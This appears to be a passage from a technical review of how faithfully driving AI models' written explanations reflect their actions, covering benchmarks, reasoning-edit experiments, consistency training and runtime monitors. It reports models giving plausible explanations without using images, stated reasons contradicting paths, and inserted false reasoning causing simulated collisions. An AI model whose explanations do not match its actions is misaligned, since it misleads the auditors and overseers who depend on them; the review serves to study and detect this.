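| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception: what surrounding objects are doing | 400 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Prediction: what they will do next | 61 | 40.7 | 24.4 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
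| Planning: what the ego vehicle should do | 600 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour: the ego vehicle's steering and speed | 200 | 38.6 | 29.6 | 45.4 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o scored almost as well without images as with them. Xie and colleagues describe the scores without images as closely aligned with the normal ones, but on prediction, the largest Qwen2-VL fell from 49.35 to 5.57 and DriveLM from 44.33 to 4.70. A drop like this could be the better result if it means the model stopped inventing answers.

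A typical perception question asks whether an object at certain coordinates in a certain camera's image is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The coordinates are a clue, because an object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle going ahead. GPT-4o got 59.0% of these questions right with images and 59.5% without them. One version of the model LLaVA-1.5 got exactly 50% both times, because it always answered "going ahead". People, who saw only 15 of the 200 moments, got 93.3% right with clear images and 33.3% in fog. In the original DriveLM data, going ahead is the right answer to about 78.6% of the questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers to make guesses less likely to be right.

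The explanations also stayed plausible. One planning question was what the ego vehicle could do about an object behind it on the left, which was a motorcycle. With the image, the large Qwen2-VL misidentified it as a stop sign, recommended stopping and scored 43. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. The right action was to keep going at the same speed, so the two recommendations were about equally wrong, but the judge gave one 10 points for accuracy and the other 30.

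When the question mentioned the damage to the image, several models more often said that they couldn't determine the answer. Their accuracy fell, by about 20 percentage points for LLaVA-NeXT. A multiple-choice test always counts that response as an error, while a guess is sometimes right, so training a model to do well on such a test would train it to guess.

The 12 models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of images. Xie and colleagues also favoured examples that GPT-4o could interpret, which may have raised its scores. But the problem with the test doesn't depend on the age of the models. If a model can score 73 with blank images, a score of 76 with real ones is very weak evidence that its explanations are based on what the images show. Any benchmark could report both scores with little extra work.

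### Scoring the parts of an explanation

A single score doesn't show which part of an explanation is wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) includes a judge that scores reasoning about the ego vehicle's behaviour against a reference, from 0 to 5. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly correct but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly incorrect. An engineer who sees a 3 can't tell whether the model missed a pedestrian or merely left out a detail.

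*CausalDriveBench* (2026) scores a model's answer separately from its reasoning. It gives 13 models a navigation command, the ego vehicle's past motion, and camera images from four moments, then asks a question about causes. A program checks the yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer against a label. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score the reasoning from 0 (missing) to 2 (present) on each of four criteria: where things are, the mechanism, the conditions under which it applies, and consistency with the answer.

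The average of the four scores can still mislead, because reasoning that omits only the positions and reasoning that omits only the conditions would both average 1.5. A planner can get the positions from perception, but it may have no other source for the conditions. The two judges' averages had a correlation of 0.97, so it hardly matters which one is used. The correlation doesn't measure their agreement with people, since both judges could give high scores to the same plausible mistake.

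*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) has a judge score a model's reasoning against human-written steps on scales from 1 to 10. One scale, "Faithfulness-Step", measures how well the model's steps match the human ones, which is different from faithfulness to the model in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Another, "Hallucination", covers irrelevant or invented steps that don't align with the human steps. If the model correctly mentions a cyclist that the human steps leave out, a judge that follows this definition closely may mark the cyclist as invented.

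The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that driving benchmarks test different parts of the path from reasoning to action, and it calls for checks at the level of individual objects and rules. Most of the language benchmarks it covers don't test whether the reasoning changes the final trajectory.

### One recorded future and a 70% forecast

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a predictor gives an oncoming car a 70% chance of yielding and the car doesn't yield, that doesn't refute the forecast, but it is slight evidence for a rival predictor that gave yielding a 20% chance. The rival gave not yielding an 80% chance and the first predictor gave it 30%, so the outcome favours the rival by a factor of about 2.7.

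A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the cars to which it gives a 70% probability of yielding, about 70% should yield. The Brier score measures the errors in a set of such forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

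In an invented example, three predictors forecast whether each of ten cars will yield. Seven cars do.

| Cars | What they did | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Yielded | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Yielded | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Did not yield | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.21** | **0.08** | **0.27** |

For predictor A, the calculation is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on these ten cars but don't distinguish between them, so a planner would have to treat all ten alike. Predictor B gives low probabilities to the three dangerous cars but raises one false alarm. Predictor C is overconfident and does worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

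A predictor can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating a probability. If the true probability is p and the predictor outputs q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score reaches its minimum, which is the best value, only when q equals p. The judge in DriveBench instead follows a guide that, for planning questions, gives up to 15 points for a stated probability and deducts points if the probability is missing, implausible or at odds with the action. In the motorcycle example, both answers gave the probability as "high", but the judge gave one 5 points and the other 12.

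Ten cases are far too few for a reliable test. Even if every car had a 70% chance of yielding, the chance that exactly seven out of ten would yield is only 27%. With 1,000 such forecasts, the share of cars that yield would normally be within about 3 percentage points of 70%. The cases also need to be reasonably independent, and 1,000 forecasts about the same queue of traffic would not be.

Calibration tests a predictor's probabilities but not the reasons it gives for them. A predictor could attach "because it has a give-way sign" to every forecast, even where there is no sign, without changing its Brier score.

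### When the ego vehicle changes the outcome

The ego vehicle acts on its forecasts, and its actions can change whether they come true. Suppose the predictor expects a van to cut in, the planner brakes and sounds the horn, and the van stays in its lane. The recording shows no cut-in, so a score based on it counts the forecast as an error, although the warning may have prevented a collision. Braking can also make a wrong forecast come true by opening a gap for a driver who had meant to wait.

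A forecast is easier to score if it states the ego vehicle's action, as in "30% likely to cut in if the ego vehicle holds its speed." Scoring it only on encounters in which the ego vehicle did hold its speed can be misleading, because the planner didn't choose those encounters at random. In a hypothetical set of 100 encounters with an average forecast of 30%, the planner brakes in the 40 most worrying cases and holds speed in the other 60. Six of those 60 vehicles cut in, or 10%, which makes the forecasts look far too high. If 24 of the other 40 would have cut in had the ego vehicle held its speed, the true rate is (6 + 24) / 100 = 30%, which matches the average forecast.

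Nobody can observe those 24 cases on the road. A developer could estimate them in a simulator with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, but the estimates would depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are. The developer could also run the predictor in a human-driven car without using its forecasts. The forecasts then couldn't influence the outcome, although the driver may still brake for the same van. When two actions are about equally safe, the planner could choose between them at random, which would make the recorded cases a fairer sample.

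### A procedure for scoring claims

The procedure below draws on the methods and problems above. It is not a published benchmark, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It splits an explanation into claims about the road user, the facts, the manoeuvre, the timing and the cause, then checks each claim against a reference that can show whether it is true.

Suppose the explanation is "The silver van will merge in 4 seconds because its lane ends." The ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to get past, so the planner holds its speed. The van is actually white and merges after 2 seconds. As in the earlier overtaking example, the penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for a conflict.

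| Claim | Reference | Result | Cost of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road user: the silver van | The video and the tracked object | Right vehicle, wrong colour | 0 |
| Fact: its lane ends | A current survey of the road | True | 0 |
| Manoeuvre: it will merge | The recorded future | True | 0 |
| Timing: in 4 seconds | The recorded trajectory | Wrong by 2 seconds | 99 |
| Cause: because its lane ends | None of the five references | Unsettled | Unknown |

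The last column is the weight of each error:

weight = cost of the action chosen with the original claim − cost of the action chosen with the claim corrected

With the right timing, the planner would have braked, at a penalty of 1, instead of running into a conflict, at a penalty of 100, so the timing error has a weight of 99, the difference between the two. Correcting the colour would have changed nothing. If the manoeuvre had come with a probability, one recording couldn't have shown whether that probability was right either. The tester would have to pool the forecast with many similar ones and calculate a Brier score.

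Correcting one claim at a time can miss errors, for the same reason that removing one car at a time can miss a car's influence. If either of two false claims is enough to make the planner hold its speed, correcting only one leaves the decision unchanged, and both get a weight of zero. The tester should therefore also correct them together.

Testers should also score missing claims, or a developer could avoid errors by making explanations vague. If an explanation omits the timing, the tester can calculate how much stating it correctly would have improved the outcome. An auditor should also see the unweighted results, because a mistake that was harmless in the test might be dangerous at another junction.

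A language model could do the splitting and some of the checking. It would answer narrow questions, such as whether the text reads "left" or "right", and people could verify a sample of its answers. The sentence about nudging around the truck would fail this check because both the manoeuvre and the blocked side are wrong.

The tester should leave the claim about the cause out of the average until someone decides whether it describes the van's driver or the predictor. If it describes the predictor, the tester has to check it by editing the map so that the lane continues and running the predictor again.

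## Testing whether stated reasons match what the model does

Editing the map can show whether a forecast depended on the lane ending. When a model writes its reason as text before it produces a path, a tester can also edit the reason. Researchers have done this with vision-language-action models, which explain the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, so the experimental results below concern the ego vehicle's path, not forecasts of what other vehicles will do.

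One way to test a stated reason is to edit it, keep the camera images the same and see whether the trajectory changes. Another is to edit nothing and check whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre in the text. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model that writes "Stop for the pedestrian" and brakes passes the second test. If it would have braked just as hard with the text changed to "Keep your speed", it fails the first, because the text had no effect on the trajectory.

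Much of the evidence comes from Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from NVIDIA that write one sentence of reasoning before each trajectory. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), each reason in the training data is tied to a driving decision and includes only the factors that motivated it. The labelling method also tries to exclude later events, whereas GPT-4 could see them when it wrote the answers in WOMD-Reasoning. The component that generates Alpamayo's trajectory receives both the text and the processed images, so the images can affect the path directly. In CW-Net, images can affect the path only through the named concepts.

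### Editing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. They made five kinds of edit to each model's own reasoning.

| Edit | What happens to the reason |
| --- | --- |
| Delete | The text disappears |
| Filler | Meaningless dots and line breaks of the same length replace it |
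| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces it |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right" |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on |

A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each reason, and they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

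effect of an edit = D(path with edited reason, path with original reason) − D(path with paraphrased reason, path with original reason)

D is the ADE or FDE between two of the model's own trajectories, so it measures how far the path moved, not how good it was. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres.

To judge whether such a number is large, the researchers blanked the model's cameras and measured how far that moved the path. DriveBench also used blank images, but to see whether a model's answers changed. The table shows each edit's effect on ADE as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the published averages. AutoVLA appears twice because the researchers ran it on two datasets, DriveLM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

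| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's trajectory changes a lot when the text before it is deleted, but hardly changes when the meaning of that text is reversed. An auditor who tested only deletion might wrongly conclude that the trajectory followed from the content of the stated reasons. For Alpamayo 1.5, the three edits that change the meaning have by far the largest effects, at 14% to 19%.

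Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changes its path no more than paraphrasing the reason does, probably because the images contain the same information. Similarly, in the attribution example, removing one of the two slow trucks changed little because the other provided the same information. A false reason, however, contradicts the images and visibly changes the path. A reason can therefore affect the path without being necessary for it.

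Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. But they compare its effect with that of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change, and 19% of that effect is still an average of 0.64 metres along the path and 2.1 metres at the end. Two metres can determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk or on it. The measure also ignores direction, so a car that moved 0.64 metres left when the text was "nudge right" would count as responding to the text.

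An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found that removing the reasoning from its driving models lowered their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. Manalu and colleagues point out that the study compared models trained with and without reasoning. It therefore tested whether learning to write reasons makes a model a better planner. To test whether a trained model uses its stated reason in a given scene, a tester has to keep the model fixed and edit the reasoning text, as Manalu and colleagues did.

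### Removing the object from the picture

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images of every camera. They then ran the model again, and it wrote a new reason and produced a new path.

Traces of a removed object could spoil this test, because red light on the road still suggests a braking car. The researchers had five people rate images edited with three removal tools, and chose one that also erases shadows, reflections and glare. It scored 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. They then discarded any scene in which the object was still recognisable, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

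None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still there, which is good evidence that the models rely on the images when they name objects. It doesn't show that the path depends on the reason, and in some scenes the two didn't change together. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs and don't report how often they occur.

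### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues used the models' unedited outputs for the comparison test. They kept the scenes in which the stated reason included a move to the left or right, then checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Paths that ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
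| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On this measure, Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction is no better than chance, although it was the model that responded most consistently to changes in meaning. AutoVLA's path nearly always matches its text but barely responds when the meaning changes.

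AutoVLA's stated reasons could match its actions well because both follow the driving instruction it receives along with the images. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and steer left without the sentence influencing the steering. This would explain both of AutoVLA's results, but Manalu and colleagues didn't test it by varying the instruction.

### Braking for a car that isn't there

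In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They tested it alongside Alpamayo R1 and ORION in the driving simulator CARLA. On an empty road, they replaced the model's stated reason with sentences such as "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane."

They first put each model's own reason back through the same replacement procedure. This produced no meaningful change in the path, so inserting text did not by itself cause the effects below. The distances are changes in how far forward Alpamayo 1.5 planned to be after two seconds.

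| Inserted reason | Urban road | Suburban road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 0 m | 0 m |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.23 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m |
| Stop for a car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m |

Every change is in the direction the text implies. When the car drove with the false reason about a stopped car inserted at every step, the small differences accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. For Alpamayo R1, the same sentence shortened the two-second plan by only 0.07 metres.

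Changing ORION's text changed its planned path, but in ways that had nothing to do with the text's meaning. Reasons about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it plan to go slightly further forward. One of its own reasons recommended maintaining speed but made it slow down (−0.43 metres), and shuffling the words of that text into nonsense had almost the same effect (−0.42 metres). Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times in each part of the text shortened the path by 3.7 metres. A tester who checked only whether the path changed, and not the direction of the change, might have called ORION's reasoning faithful.

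ORION nevertheless did well when Nguyen and colleagues compared its text with its path. Its planned speed matched what it had written about accelerating, holding speed or slowing down in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 13% to 100%. The 13% occurred on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the model had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for braking, so the text and path differed more in timing than in what to do.

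### How much the two studies disagree

Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as weakly coupled to its driving, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as strongly causal. The descriptions differ partly because the two groups measured the effect differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text had a regular effect in the expected direction, while Manalu and colleagues compared the size of that effect with the effect of losing the cameras. A small effect can be very regular, so both descriptions can be true.

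The distances can be roughly compared. If the car in the simulator brakes at a constant rate, its shortfall grows with the square of time, so 0.39 metres after two seconds becomes 0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² = 4.0 metres by the end of Alpamayo's 6.4-second trajectory. In Manalu and colleagues' test, negating the decision moved the endpoint by 2.0 metres more than a paraphrase did. The two distances differ by about a factor of two, much less than "weak" and "strong" suggest.

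Differences in the experimental settings could explain a gap of that size. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, and CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision, which gives the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their effect sizes upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format the model was built for. Producing the 20-metre difference also required a false reason at every step, while Manalu and colleagues edited the reason once per scene.

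The manoeuvres also differ. Nguyen and colleagues tested speed, while the 71 of 155 scenes concern steering. A model could learn to match its braking to its text without learning to do the same for steering. Nobody has yet run the same edits on the same model in both settings, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

The two studies do agree that a match between a model's text and its path is poor evidence that the text influenced the path. AutoVLA had the best match in one study and ORION had the best in the other, but neither model responded much to what the text meant.

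### When a faithful reason is dangerous

If a model's path depends on its stated reason, a false reason can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The researchers think that text can override the images only when the obstacle is hard to see, although four runs per case is weak evidence for where that limit lies.

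Models can also produce false text on their own. On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and didn't finish in any of four attempts. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

This puts the needs of a planner and an auditor in conflict. The auditor wants the reason to influence the path, because otherwise it is useless for explaining a crash. For the planner, that influence gives errors another way to reach the steering. ORION is safe from errors in its reasons to the extent that its path does not depend on them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either catching false reasons before they affect the path or limiting how far a reason can alter a safety-critical decision.

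### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also train a model to do what it writes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes a critic, called Pinocchio, that checks five links in a model's output:

1. from the camera image to the description of the scene
2. from the description to the justification
3. from the justification to a named manoeuvre
4. from the manoeuvre to the path
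5. from the justification directly to the path

The output counts as consistent only if all five links hold. During training, the driving model received one reward for a path close to the human driver's and another for links that the critic accepted. The researchers trained the model on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | ADE from the human driver's path | Fully consistent outputs |
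| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for the path, plus a test of swapped reasons | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Reward for the path and the critic's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with training for the path alone, adding the critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points and increased the error by only about 4%. However, the critic learned from labels written by Google's Gemini, and Gemini also scored the final outputs, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

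The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three scenes) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

They prove that a model that derives its path from its reasoning must pass all five checks, assuming the checks are perfect. But passing doesn't show that the model uses its reasoning, because it could compute the path directly from the images and also write text that fits it perfectly. Training for consistency could make this harder to detect by removing mismatches that would reveal it. An auditor would still have to edit the trained model's reasons to test whether its path changes.

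### Using the reason to check the plan

A mismatch between the text and the path might warn that one of them is wrong, even if the text has no influence on the path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea in *Drive the Thoughts* with DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real drives.

Before comparing a reason with the path, they checked whether it was reliable, meaning that it was true of the scene, recommended a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Of the 150 reasons, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim about the scene that was false or that the images didn't support. In routine driving, 40 of the 52 reasons about following another vehicle were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about lane changes were, and lane changes are where a reliable reason would be most useful to a planner.

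People then compared each of the 100 reliable reasons with its trajectory, and separately judged whether the trajectory was safe.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path doesn't carry out the reason | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path carries out the reason | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Paths that were inconsistent with the model's stated reasons were unsafe in 27% of cases, compared with 3% for consistent paths. The link is promising, but it is based on nine unsafe paths, and one person labelled most of the data. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, ten were inconsistent.

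### Why the monitor needed the lane

Yu and colleagues built software monitors to find the inconsistent paths. The simplest monitor that used a language model as judge gave the model the stated reason and the trajectory as a list of positions. These positions are measured from a straight line in the direction the car faces at the start, so on a bend, a car that stays perfectly in its lane moves steadily away from that line.

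In one example, the stated reason was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where it started, and the judge flagged a contradiction. Relative to the centre of its lane, however, the car moved 1.5 metres left, as stated, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

The better monitor therefore takes the lanes from a detailed map, finds the route that best fits the trajectory and adds the car's distance from the lane centre to the judge's input. F1 scores rose for all four judges, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. With Claude Opus 5.5, the best judge, false positives fell from 15 to 4 and correct detections rose from 18 to 21. Even a model with 4 billion parameters scored higher with lane positions (0.71) than Opus did without them (0.61). The researchers also adapted the scoring guide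 and examples to the new information, so the lane positions may not explain all of the improvement.

To check some stated reasons, a monitor also needs the position of the vehicle ahead. In one of the remaining errors, a judge rejected "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the ego vehicle sped up slightly. The judge's input did not include the lead vehicle's position, so it could not determine whether the gap was shrinking.

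### Does the road explain the 71 of 155?

Manalu and colleagues also classified each path as left or right by where it ended, without reference to the lane. Their method would classify the car that nudged left around the trash bin as having gone right, so bends in the road could explain some of the 84 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason seemed to contradict its path.

A slight bend is enough to do this. Over a distance L, a bend of radius R carries a car sideways by about L² / 2R. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves it 64² / 1,000 = 4.1 metres sideways. Any bend tighter than about 1,400 metres would hide a nudge of 1.5 metres in the other direction. The problem would affect AutoVLA less if its "left" and "right" mostly refer to turns at junctions, and the 7-metre gap between its paths suggests that many do.

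But bends probably can't explain the whole result. If roads bent left as often as right, the bends would add scatter to both groups of paths, but the "left" paths would still lie to the left of the "right" ones on average. With nudges of 1.5 metres each way, the gap should be around 3 metres, but Manalu and colleagues found a gap of 0.01 metres. Many nudges may end before the trajectory does, since a car usually returns to the middle of its lane after passing a parked truck, and a test of the endpoint would miss them.

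The figure of 71 in 155 is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's actions contradict its stated reasons more than half the time. Rescoring the same scenes by the car's distance from the lane centre as it passes the obstacle would give a much better estimate.

### Fast enough, and right often enough

Alpamayo's simulator asks it for a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds for each.

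| Monitor, with lane positions except for the fixed rules | Typical time per plan | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 2 ms | 0.38 |
| Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities and no text | 102 ms | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not measured | 0.82 |

DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. Checking every plan may not be necessary, since each covers several seconds and overlaps with the next, but a warning that arrives 3.75 seconds late is of little use when a car is about to cut in. Jev is almost fast enough to check every plan, but it falsely flagged 22 of the 74 consistent paths.

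False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 7 of its 25 alarms (28%) were about an unsafe path. That share is so high only because 9% of the paths in the test were unsafe. Suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 is unsafe. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is then

precision = (0.0001 × 7/9) / (0.0001 × 7/9 + 0.9999 × 18/91) = 0.00039

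In 10,000 plans, which is less than 17 minutes of driving, the monitor would raise about 1,978 false alarms and have a 78% chance of catching the one unsafe plan. Only about one alarm in 2,500 would be correct. A planner that braked at each alarm would brake about twice a second. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag at most about one safe plan in 13,000.

The false-alarm rate could be lower on ordinary roads, because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety and the model is more reliable in routine driving. Alarms on consecutive plans would also often concern the same event. Waiting for two alarms in a row helps a little. With Qwen as the judge, it raised the precision for finding inconsistent paths from 58% to 88% but cut the share of inconsistent paths found from 88% to 60%.

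A better judge of consistency wouldn't solve this. Of the 18 safe paths that the best monitor flagged, 14 really were inconsistent with their reasons. A perfect judge would flag all 19 safe paths that were inconsistent with their reasons and still miss the two unsafe paths that matched theirs. Most mismatches are harmless, such as slowing down where the text called for a complete stop.

The alarms may be more useful to an auditor, who can sort through recordings without stopping a car. At these rates, a flagged plan is about four times as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random, but the auditor would still have to review about 2,500 flagged plans for each unsafe one.

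### Reasons that change in the fog

A monitor could instead watch for sudden changes in the model's stated reason. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving scenes, then added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images and ran it again. The stated reason changed in about a third of the cases. When it changed, the path moved 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

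Those distances are the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the trajectory, not averages. If every point moved by the same amount, 21.8 metres would correspond to 21.8 / √64 = 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. This conversion does not change the ratio of 5.3.

The finding could mean that a change in the explanation changes the car's path. It could also mean that heavy noise disrupts both the explanation and the path, without either affecting the other. Comparing cases with the same type and strength of corruption helps distinguish these two possibilities.

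| Corruption | Explanations that changed | How many times further the path moved when they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light fog | 17% | 13.5 |
| Mild noise | 18% | 12.8 |
| Glare | 32% | 7.5 |
| Heavy fog | 34% | 4.5 |
| Darkness | 39% | 4.1 |
| Severe noise | 53% | 2.7 |

The ratio stays well above 1 in every row, so differences in severity between rows can't fully explain the result. But the same noise can hide a distant car in one scene and nothing important in another. In the first scene, the model may fail to account for the car in both its text and its path, which would produce the same pattern. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that their result is a correlation and that the text and the path may depend on the same earlier step.

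A tester could check whether fog changes the path through the model's explanation by keeping the foggy images but inserting the explanation the model wrote for the clear ones. If the path moved back towards where it was with the clear images, the explanation had caused some of the change. If the path didn't move, the fog had affected it independently of the explanation.

The researchers also limited Alpamayo R1's text to a single token, which raised its average distance from the human driver's path on clear images from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. The model drives better when it generates more text, but this doesn't show that the content of the text matters, so the filler test would be useful here.

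For a warning system, the cause matters less, since a changed explanation could reveal a failing camera even if the explanation has no effect on the path. But the signal is weakest under severe noise, when it would be most useful. There, it missed 37% of the large changes in path and raised a false alarm in 27% of the other cases. It also needed a clear version of the same image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have.

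### The same tests for another vehicle

LC-LLM would suit both tests because it writes out notable features of the motorway scene before it forecasts the target vehicle's path.

To edit its reasons, a tester could take a scene where the model writes "left front free" and forecasts a left lane change, and proceed as follows:

1. Put the model's own features back and check that the forecast stays the same with the same random seed.
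2. Replace the features with a paraphrase, such as "no slower vehicle to the left front", and let the model write the rest many times. Count how often it forecasts a left lane change.
3. Change the features to "left front blocked" without altering the speeds and positions in the scene description, and count again.
4. Restore the features to the model's control, put a slower vehicle to the left front in the scene description, and count once more.

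The tester should not edit the behaviour that LC-LLM writes before its final answer. That behaviour already contains the forecast, so changing it would show only that the model can copy its own answer. Counting the forecasts across many complete answers also avoids the false certainty that appears once the model has written a behaviour.

The effect of the stated reason is then

effect = P(left change | edited features) − P(left change | paraphrased features)

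Suppose the model forecasts a left lane change in 78% of answers with the paraphrase, 70% with the edited features and 20% with the slower vehicle in the scene. Compared with the paraphrase, editing the stated reason lowers the rate by 8 points, and changing the actual traffic lowers it by 58. An auditor could conclude that the forecast depends on the gap to the left, but mostly not through the sentence that describes it.

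To compare the reason with the forecast, the tester should measure the target's path from the centre of its own lane, so that a bend doesn't look like a lane change. Checking claims about other vehicles also requires those vehicles' positions. In the motorway scene, the ego vehicle draws level with the target after 1.6 seconds, and the target's forecast path has moved only 0.2 metres to the left after 2 seconds. That path is consistent with "It will move over once the car behind has passed" but not with "It will move over immediately". A tester who looked only at the endpoint would accept both explanations.

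If a predictor outputs several futures, the tester has to compare each reason with the future it is meant to explain, because a reason for merging doesn't contradict an alternative path that stays in lane.

Neither test appears to have been published for a model that predicts the motion of other vehicles. The deletion tests on motion predictors changed the road users in the input, not a written reason. LC-LLM is one model suitable for these tests. Xu and colleagues describe another, CoT-Drive, which treats trajectory prediction as a reasoning task. A tester who can run such a model could make the comparison without knowing what any driver was thinking.
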